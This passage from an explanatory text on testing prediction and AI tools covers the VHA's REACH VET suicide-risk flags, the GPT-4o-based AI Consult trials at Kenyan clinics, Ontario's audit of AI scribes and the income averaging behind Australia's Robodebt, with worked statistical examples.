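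A death without a flag does not show that the software has failed either, because 270 patients a year will die unflagged even if it works exactly as claimed. The family will still reasonably ask why nobody flagged the patient, and an inquiry might find a fault, such as a missing diagnosis.

### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Suppose a change in how hospitals record diagnoses halves the share of deaths that the software captures, from 10% to 5%. The expected number of deaths among flagged patients falls from 30 a year to 15. The standard deviation of a count with an expected value of 30 is √30, or about 5.5, so 15 is nearly three standard deviations below 30. If the health system investigates whenever the yearly count is 19 or less, it has about an 88% chance of catching the failure in the first year and a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal year.

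A clinic with 10,000 of these patients would have 100 flagged patients and expect 0.3 suicides among them a year, or 0.15 after the failure. The chance of seeing no suicides among flagged patients in ten years is 5% if the software is working and 22% if it has failed. Even a decade without a suicide would be weak evidence of a failure, and the clinic would need 100 years to collect as much evidence as the whole system gets in one year.

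The real VHA facilities are in the same position. A rate of 3.4 deaths a month among flagged patients is about 41 a year nationwide, or an average of 0.29 a year at each of the 141 facilities.

The deaths also take a long time to reach the records. According to McCarthy, reports from VHA sites identify only about one in three suicides among patients, so researchers rely on death certificates. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA releases annual Veteran suicide prevention report, updated with 2023 data* announced the figures for 2023, the latest available. Kime (2026) covered them that February in *Veteran suicide rate slightly increased, latest report finds*. A fault that could be detected from one year of deaths might therefore go unnoticed for three years.

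Clinics that have recorded no deaths can use the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in any of n cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring in n independent cases, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If the clinic has no suicides among its 100 flagged patients in a year, the rate could still be as high as 3%, ten times what the software claims. The upper limit falls to 0.3% only after about 1,000 patient-years without a suicide. The rule applies to reassuring results too. If staff telephone 500 flagged patients and the call harms none of them, calls could still harm up to 0.6% of patients, or about 38 of the 6,300 flagged each month.

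The rule applies only when there are no events. With one event, the limit is about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that staff would have learned of any event. If they hear of only a third of suicides, the limit after hearing of none is about 9/n.

### Did the programme prevent attempts or deaths?

The software tends to flag people at their worst, often soon after a suicide attempt, so many would improve without any outreach. To separate this improvement from the programme's effect, McCarthy and colleagues applied the algorithm to records from before the programme and found the patients it would have flagged. They also looked, in both periods, at patients in the next tier, between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%, who did not enter the programme.

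Among flagged patients, the share with a documented attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before. In the next tier it fell by 4 points. In the earlier period the two falls were 7 and 3 points. The estimated effect of the programme is the difference between these differences:

(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points fewer patients with an attempt

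Adjusting for age and sex gave an estimate of 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). This more than doubled the effect, which is surprising because the groups were similar in age and sex. Small differences in the groups' earlier trends also remained. However, clinicians who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Flagged patients also completed slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

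The study found no effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) repeated the analysis with patients identified up to June 2021 and also found no effect. The table shows the estimated suicide rate with the programme divided by the rate expected without it.

| Follow-up | Suicides in all groups | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
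|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 | 0.83–1.69 |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 | 0.94–1.67 |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |

At 24 months, the result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in suicides to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months, but they had about 247,000. The 12-month result is compatible with at most a small benefit, but Dent and colleagues warn that the comparison may not have accounted for every difference between the groups.

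This uncertainty also affects the accuracy figures, because successful outreach would make correct predictions look wrong, as successful sepsis alerts do. Harris and colleagues think this happened rarely, partly because the 2021 evaluation found no effect on deaths, but that evaluation was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### Getting more evidence

Pooling data across clinics is the most obvious remedy. With 0.3 expected deaths a year among flagged patients at each clinic, a hundred clinics would have 30, which is enough to detect a halving within a year if the software works about equally well in all of them. If it had become no better than chance at ten clinics and worked normally at the other 90, the expected total would drop only to about 27, and nobody would notice. It makes more sense to pool clinics that could share a fault, such as those that have just changed their records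 system. Twenty such clinics would have 6 expected deaths a year, so in five years they would provide as much evidence as all hundred do in one.

Small groups of patients are as hard to study as small clinics. Harris and colleagues also examined veterans who had recently been in contact with the criminal courts or prison. About three flagged patients in this group died by suicide in the five months studied, an average of 0.6 a month. Their suicide rate was 14 times that of unflagged veterans in the group, but the confidence interval ran from 4 to 49.

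A clinic can also use evidence from another population. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) did this for military clinics and suggests that they might avoid the cost of developing their own models. This approach assumes that the same inputs carry the same risk in both populations, which a small clinic has too few deaths to check.

Waiting longer has a similar drawback. Ten years of deaths from one clinic can substitute for one year from ten clinics only if the software, the patients and their treatment stay much the same. The VHA replaced the REACH VET model after eight years, by which time a clinic that had begun counting in 2017 would have expected two or three deaths among flagged patients. Following each patient for longer also adds deaths, but the model estimates risk over 30 days, so a suicide 20 months after a flag is poor evidence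 about the patient's risk on the day of the flag.

Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths. When Harris and colleagues counted both, the monthly number of events among flagged patients rose from 3.4 to about 325, and the PPV rose from 0.054% to 5.2%. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* explores combined outcomes as a way to reach more people at risk. Using them to test suicide prediction, however, assumes that a model that is good at finding attempts is also good at finding deaths.

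That assumption looks doubtful here. Flagged patients had 170 times the rate of the combined outcome, but only 19 times the rate of suicide. About 99% of the events among them were non-fatal attempts, so if the model began to miss half the suicides it now captures, the monthly count would fall only from about 325 to 323. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in poorer physical health than those who survive an attempt. They suggest this may be why the programme was associated with fewer attempts but not fewer deaths.

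Near misses, such as a patient with a suicide plan whom a nurse happens to telephone in time, could add still more cases. Counting them assumes that they have the same causes as deaths and that staff report them consistently. Staff watch flagged patients more closely, so they will probably notice more near misses among them, and the count will then seem to confirm the flags. Reports could also rise only because a hospital has encouraged its staff to report.

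The last option is to test the outreach instead of the prediction. A hospital system could contact a random half of its flagged patients and compare the two halves. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would need slightly more than twice as many patients in each half as Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives. In the 2021 evaluation, about 22,000 patients a year entered the flagged group for the first time in the study period. At that rate, and with the event rates above, a national trial would take this long to recruit:

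| Effect of outreach | Patients in each half | Years to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer suicides within six months | 540,000 | 49 |
| 50% fewer suicides within six months | 17,000 | 1.5 |
| 10% fewer attempts and suicides within 30 days | 28,000 | 2.5 |

A trial could therefore detect a large effect on deaths or a modest one on attempts, but not a modest effect on deaths. It would also require withholding outreach from patients at very high risk. The VHA could avoid this by extending outreach to a random half of the next risk tier, which doesn't get it now, but it would then have to assume that the top tier would respond in the same way.

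A trial of outreach wouldn't show whether the flags are accurate. Outreach might fail because the software chose the wrong patients or because a phone call and a safety plan don't help the right ones. If outreach worked equally well for patients chosen at random, the software would have contributed nothing to a good result. To test the software's contribution, the trial would have to compare patients the software chose with patients chosen another way.

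### Version 2.0

The VHA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, after criticism of the model's inputs. In The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024), the non-profit newsroom The Fuller Project reported that the first version gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The first version also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. The organisation Disabled American Veterans had raised similar concerns in a report two months earlier, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). Version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

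Counting deaths could hardly have revealed this problem. Women made up 7% of flagged patients in the 2021 evaluation, so if they died by suicide at the same rate as flagged men, there would be about three such deaths a year among them nationwide. The list of inputs was available immediately, but a missing input doesn't prove that the model ranked women badly, because other inputs, such as a diagnosis of depression, may carry some of the same information.

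Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a new model that uses 650 predictors and the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The laboratory reports that the model identifies cases better than the earlier one and performs equitably across demographic groups. But it also has ten times as many inputs, so there are more places where a change in the records could damage the score. Known-answer tests can find some of these faults before data on deaths are available. If the VA keeps to its current schedule, it will publish data on deaths from the second half of 2025 in early 2028.

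### Whether such a weak prediction is worth acting on

One objection to suicide-risk flags is that nearly everyone flagged is a false positive, and the flags miss nearly everyone who dies by suicide. The objection predates the software; McCarthy and colleagues cite a 1954 paper on the limits of predicting infrequent events. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* warns that poor predictive value can place an unsustainable burden on clinics. Some coordinators interviewed for Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach patients who didn't respond.

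Even a perfect list would have a PPV below 3%, because flags far outnumber suicides, as Geolitica's predictions far outnumbered crimes. But that limit doesn't fully explain the actual PPV of 0.054%. The list included only three or four of the 179 patients who died by suicide in an average month.

The value of a flag depends on what staff do about it. If outreach prevented one in ten of the 30 deaths among the health system's 10,000 flagged patients, it would save three lives, or about one for every 3,300 people contacted. Many people would think that justifies a phone call and a treatment review for each patient, but few would accept keeping 3,300 people in hospital against their will to save one. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption that the evaluations can neither confirm nor rule out.

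Defenders can also point out that about one flagged patient in twenty attempts or dies by suicide within 30 days, so the calls reach many people in serious trouble. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the model identified veterans whom other methods had not. Those methods also miss many patients who die by suicide. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who reported no suicidal thoughts in answer to a screening question. The question still identifies a larger share of the patients who die by suicide than the flag does, presumably because it picks out far more people.

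The total number of veteran suicides is too blunt a measure for testing REACH VET. Some critics judge the VA's efforts by this total, which has barely changed since 2008 despite a huge increase in spending. Of the 6,398 veterans who died by suicide in 2023, 61% had not received VA health care in the last year of their lives. If REACH VET prevented a tenth of the 41 or so deaths a year among flagged patients, the total would fall by about four. The total fell by 44 between 2022 and 2023, but Kime reports that the suicide rate rose because there were fewer veterans.

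Ronald Kessler, who helped to develop the original model, told Government Executive that the VA could reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money and effort, if it applied a different model to patients who had recently been in hospital. His research on this was still under way, so the claim needs an independent check. The VHA could do that without contacting anybody, by using old records to draw up both lists at the same length and counting the suicides on each. If Kessler is right, the original model's list would contain about 41 deaths a year and the other more than 120, and a single year of records would be enough to show the difference.

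## Language-model advice in clinics: expert ratings against patient outcomes

A suicide-risk flag means the same thing for every patient, so an evaluator with enough records can test it by counting deaths. Written advice from a large language model (LLM), software that produces text, is harder to test. One paragraph may cast doubt on a diagnosis, suggest a blood test and recommend a cheaper drug, while the advice for the next patient may contain completely different claims, and none of these claims has to come with a probability. Advice can also differ from an expert's without being wrong, because two good doctors may treat the same cough differently. The supplier may also replace the model before anyone has finished testing it.

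Evaluators often get around this by asking experts to rate the care that staff gave with and without the advice. These ratings are process measures, meaning they describe how staff did their work. They are available for every patient without a long wait, but they matter only if better-rated care also makes patients healthier. Researchers have tested one tool in Kenya using both expert ratings and patient outcomes.

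### Testing the colour of an alert

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Each time the officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record (without the name) to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read. Red means a safety problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

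An alert's colour is easier to test than the text. If visits ending in a red alert contained no more mistakes than those ending in a green one, that would count against the alerts. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) checked this in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, using physicians' ratings of the written records. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

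| Part of the visit | Last alert red | Last alert yellow | Last alert green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Alerts about diagnosis and treatment picked out the worse visits, but alerts about the choice of tests had no clear relation to the physicians' verdicts. Even when the alert was green, the physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits.

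### What the ratings showed

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The study covered 39,849 visits according to the abstract, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, selected by OpenAI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. In the main study period, from March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

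The physicians often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same visit, Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For treatment errors, κ was 0.22. Physicians who find errors in about half of visits will agree half the time by chance, so this κ means they agreed about 61% of the time. The physicians didn't know which visits involved the tool, so random disagreement can't explain its advantage and, if anything, would make a real difference harder to see.

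A habit shared by all the physicians is a bigger problem. They rated care using only the written record, and by the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If physicians rate fuller notes more highly, the tool will seem to improve care even if the care itself has not changed.

Penda also used the alerts as a process measure. In the first month, officers who saw the alerts finished almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as officers whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda had already made the software faster and adjusted its prompts after complaints about unnecessary alerts. It then began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the other group stayed at about 40%.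 This was a correcting feedback loop, but an officer can turn a red alert green either by changing the treatment or by writing a note that meets the model's criteria.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients sought care elsewhere may be a misleading measure, because patients whose medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted. A tool that led officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure.

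### What happened to the patients

A trial of AI Consult began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

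The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or other higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or slight harm.

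The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the patients analysed were in the group without the tool and 90 were in the group with it. At Zimmerman, 401 were in the group without it and 1,088 were in the group with it. If treatment failed for 1% of patients at Pipeline and 3% at Zimmerman without the tool, and the tool reduced both rates by a fifth, the combined failure rate would be 1.8% without the tool and 2.3% with it, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

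The experts' ratings in the trial favoured the tool, as they had in the earlier study. Officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both their diagnosis and their treatment plan. The trial therefore found a clear improvement in the records but not in patient outcomes.

### Explaining the gap

One explanation is that the trial had too few treatment failures. Its planners wanted to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The table shows how many patients a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting that fall or a smaller one. As with the suicide-prevention trial, these numbers are slightly more than twice those given by Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula. Patients of the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so they provide less evidence than patients of different officers. The planners multiplied the required number of patients by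 1.5 to allow for this clustering.

| Failure rate with the tool (2.0% without) | Patients per group | After allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The bottom row is the most relevant. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and 13% fewer errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial of this size would probably have missed that benefit even if the 2025 ratings were completely right, so its result is only weak evidence against them.

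Running the trial for longer wouldn't help much. The multiplier for clustering is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. The planners assumed about 90 patients per officer, which makes ρ about 0.0056. With 1,000 patients per officer, the multiplier would be 6.6. On these assumptions, the trial would need more than about 400 officers in each group to reliably detect a fall to 1.8%, however many patients each officer saw. Penda has just over 100 officers in total. Having officers alternate between weeks with and without the tool would remove much of this problem, but they might remember its advice in the weeks without it.

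Another explanation is that 14 days is too short to show some benefits. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. But there is little sign that the tool produced such delayed benefits. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw with the tool and 5.5% of those they saw without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many of the errors may also have been harmless. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. The 2025 panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed within two weeks for about one patient in fifty in the trial, so most such errors can't have led to a failure in that time. The panel's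 definition of treatment also included patient education and follow-up instructions, which an officer might give aloud without writing them down.

Finally, the raters may have given credit for documentation. Officers in the trial could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o may have written part of a treatment plan that looked better on paper. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, although that comparison included only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which suggests the advice changed at least some prescriptions.

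The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. If its planners assigned officers without regard to the earlier study, about half of the comparison group had already used AI Consult for weeks and may have learned from it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but the officers who had the tool followed it fully in only 20%.

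The small number of treatment failures is enough to explain why the result wasn't significant, and a much larger trial could solve that problem. But if the raters mostly gave higher scores to fuller notes, a larger trial would only confirm that patients do no better. To test whether they did, researchers need judges who know more about the patient than the notes contain.

### Judges who had met the patient

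*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The researchers asked 21 community health workers to examine patients and write a care plan for each, then revise it after reading feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of each plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and asked academic physicians to review the notes for 59 patients.

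Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. Whether the changes were improvements depended on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to academic physicians reading the notes of 59 patients | 63% | 48% |
| Plans with an error, according to clinic physicians who had seen the same 59 patients | 93% | 90% (could be chance) |
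| Plans with an error, according to clinic physicians, 450 patients | 64% | 63% (could be chance) |
| Wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions, according to laboratory tests | 7.4% | 7.0% (could be chance) |

The health workers gave the LLM its most favorable ratings, saying it had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. They reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of cases, but they had to explain any error they reported. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said its feedback had contained errors.

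The researchers chose the 59 patients because the clinic physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans. This made the patients unusual, but both groups of physicians judged the same plans. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic physicians rated this more favorably than the clinic physicians did. The academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks, while the clinic physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs. As in child-welfare screening, the experts may have disagreed about what matters as well as about the facts.

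The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a note, but they cover only three conditions. The feedback led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They also dropped one that would have been positive, because a health worker misunderstood advice to confirm malaria before treating it and deleted the test. The feedback also led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, which found one case. Since about 11% of the screened patients had anaemia, testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases, though a difference this small could be chance.

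Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. Of the LLM's suggested changes, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that moved toward the physician's plan and 34% of those that moved away from it, so they hardly filtered the advice. This conclusion depends on the physician's plan being better, and on classifications made by another LLM, GPT-5.

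The Nigerian study can't show whether patients would have been healthier, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans. But it does weaken the case for the Kenyan ratings, which came entirely from physicians reading notes. In Nigeria, physicians reading notes judged the LLM much more favourably than physicians who had met the patients did.

### Cases with a known answer

In a known-answer test, evaluators write the cases themselves, so they don't have to wait for patient outcomes and experts have much less to dispute. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, used this method to test AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note that later decisions rely on. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals then compared each system's notes with the recordings.

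The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results for the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved and found that every system made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

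Two recordings can show that a system makes mistakes but are too few to estimate how often. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in 20% of its notes would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of making none in either note. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

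The test found the errors, but they hardly affected which vendors were approved. The scoring rules kept the test from working as a feedback loop. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still pass.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended minimum scores, live demonstrations and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have checked each note. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the fifth. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government said it had already acted on some of the recommendations, and the auditor will check progress after two and five years.

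The minister responsible replied that the errors came from the testing phase and that doctors oversee everything the scribes produce, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary also quotes Will Falk, a health-policy researcher, who says the industry has long known that scribes of that generation invent things, and that every serious user assumes a doctor will check the notes. Officials had no reports of harm among the patients of about 5,000 doctors who use scribes. This is limited reassurance, because a wrong drug in a note may harm a patient months later, when nobody connects the harm to the note.

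If doctors' checks are the safeguard, someone should test them. Airport security has long tested its screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Most screeners will never see a real bomb, but the inserted images let a supervisor measure how many each screener catches. A hospital could similarly plant a wrong dose in a scribe's draft and see whether the doctor notices, as long as the software removes the mistake before the note enters the record.

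Penda could test AI Consult by planting mistakes in the records of invented patients, using a copy of its records system. Some cases could come from Penda's safety reports. In one, the tool failed to warn about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another it overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. If AI Consult caught 90 of 100 planted mistakes, its true sensitivity to mistakes like these would probably be between 83% and 94%. The test wouldn't measure the tool's positive predictive value, which depends on how common such mistakes are among real patients. Invented cases also tend to be tidier than real ones, in which the officer may not have recorded the important symptom.

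### Contradictory answers

A consistency check can find errors without a known answer. The evaluator gives the software the same case twice, perhaps with the symptoms in a different order, and looks for answers that can't both be true. If an LLM labels a drug safe for a pregnant patient in one answer and unsafe in the other, at least one answer is wrong. Somebody still has to look up the drug to find out which.

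Contradictions do put a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question twice for each of 100 cases and contradicts itself in 10. One answer in each of those 10 pairs must be wrong, so at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong:

error rate ≥ share of contradictory pairs ÷ 2

There is no matching upper limit. Software that recommends the same unsuitable antibiotic every time is perfectly consistent.

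The check works only for claims that can't both be true. If the software suggests one suitable antibiotic in the morning and another in the afternoon, both answers may be right. The facts of the case must also stay the same. One Penda officer complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management", which could be inconsistency. But the tool runs again whenever the officer finishes another section, so the changes may have been appropriate given new information. Penda could find out by submitting the unchanged record several times.

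### Models as judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use another LLM to do the rating. Korom and colleagues gave the physicians' instructions to two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models' ratings matched physicians' ratings more often than physicians' ratings matched one another. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult, with 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings.

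A model that usually agrees with physicians can still give a biased estimate of the difference between two groups. In the hypothetical example below, the model agrees with the physicians on about 90% of visits in both groups.

| | Physicians find an error | Model finds an error | They agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 visits without the tool | 500 | 500 | 900 |
| 1,000 visits with the tool | 500 | 400 | 900 |

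In the top row, the model misses 50 errors and wrongly reports another 50, so its mistakes cancel out. In the bottom row, all its mistakes are missed errors, perhaps because it is biased towards the style of notes that another LLM has influenced. It therefore reports a 20% reduction in errors, while the physicians find no reduction.

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that something like this may explain the larger effect, because an LLM had already assessed the notes while officers were writing them. They still think models could rate care on a large scale if physicians check a subset. The physicians would have to check a random sample from each group. The evaluator can then add the average gap between the physicians' ratings and the model's to the model's figure for that group. In the example, this raises the error rate with the tool from 40% to 50%, which removes the false benefit.

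In the Nigerian study, GPT-5 also rated the harm from the health workers' plans. Its ratings, like the clinic physicians', showed only a small reduction in harm with the LLM's feedback, which could be chance. The physicians tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. A software fault had put the original plan first for all of the first 169 patients, which would have made the LLM's feedback look better than it was, and the researchers excluded those ratings. GPT-5's ratings showed no such order effect, but it rated far more plans as harmful than the physicians did. Its comparison between plans therefore seems more trustworthy than its estimate of how many were harmful.

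### When the model changes

Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the journal accepted the results in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for one point in time, and reasonably expect newer models to reason better. But a model that is better on average may still be worse at something the clinic depends on. Changing the prompt can have the same effect.

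Nobody can run a trial with thousands of patients for every new release. A clinic can instead keep a set of cases with known answers and run the old and new versions on all of them. Suppose it has 500:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 440 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

The new version is right in 94% of cases and the old one in 90%. Only the 40 cases in which one version was right and the other wrong say anything about which is better. If the versions were equally good, those cases should split about evenly, and a standard test, McNemar's, compares the actual split with an even one:

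(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

This is well above 3.84, the cut-off at the 5% level, so the improvement is probably real. A physician should still read the 10 cases that the new version got wrong and the old one got right. If one of them is a missed warning about a drug in pregnancy, the clinic may want to fix the prompt before switching.

The clinic has to keep some of the cases secret, because a supplier could train its next model on published ones. It also has to update the answers when treatment guidelines change. The Auditor General of Ontario says the arrangement with the 20 scribe vendors began in April 2025, while Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that doctors received the recommendations in 2024. Either way, the tests were more than a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026, and some of the products had probably changed.

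After testing the new version on the fixed cases, the clinic can record its alerts on real visits without showing them, which Penda's software already allows. Physicians can then review a sample of the alerts that differ from the old version's. If the new version passes, Penda could give it to a random half of its officers first. Treatment failures would be too rare to reveal a small improvement, but a doubling from 2% to 4% would be detectable after about 1,700 patients in each group, assuming the same clustering as in the trial.

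## Robodebt and Amsterdam's fraud model: what happens to evidence of error

Testing a new version of its software helps a clinic only if somebody can act on a bad result. Officials running two welfare systems responded to bad results in opposite ways. Australian officials kept the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme going despite years of evidence that it was charging people for money they didn't owe. Amsterdam spent years developing a model to flag doubtful welfare applications, tried it on live cases for a few months and then abandoned it.

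### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt, run by Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), used a fixed calculation rather than machine learning. The pilot began in 2015, the online system followed in September 2016, and the scheme ended in June 2020, according to Justice Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Federal Court of Australia). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, published its findings in its *Report* (2023). The advocacy group Self Employed Australia reproduces many of the central passages in its *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

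DHS compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. It began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. People whose figures differed had to explain the difference online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It calculated a debt for every fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit. DHS could add a 10% penalty.

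Each debt was a claim that DHS had overpaid a person in particular fortnights, and a payslip was enough to refute it. DHS staff used to look for this evidence themselves and could legally require employers to provide it. Under Robodebt, the person had to find it, sometimes for work done five years earlier.

To see how averaging goes wrong, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $150 without losing any of it, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. Ana works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. In the other half she has no income and correctly receives $500 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work:

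(1,000 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = $5,525

The penalty would bring this to about $6,078, although she owes nothing. The table compares her with two people who received the full benefit all year and declared no income.

| Person | Actual earnings | Average per fortnight | True debt | Calculated debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,000 in 13 fortnights without benefit, nothing in the other 13 | $1,000 | $0 | $5,525 |
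| Ben | $300 in every second fortnight | $150 | $975 | $0 |
| Cara | $300 in every fortnight | $300 | $1,950 | $1,950 |

The calculation is right for Cara because her income is steady. It misses Ben's debt because his average income equals the amount he is allowed to earn. So averaging was a poor way to find overpayments, even for a government that cared only about recovering money.

### Who received the warnings

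Most of the people who received evidence of error had no power to stop the scheme. The managers running it judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so they would count Ana's false debt as a saving of $5,525.

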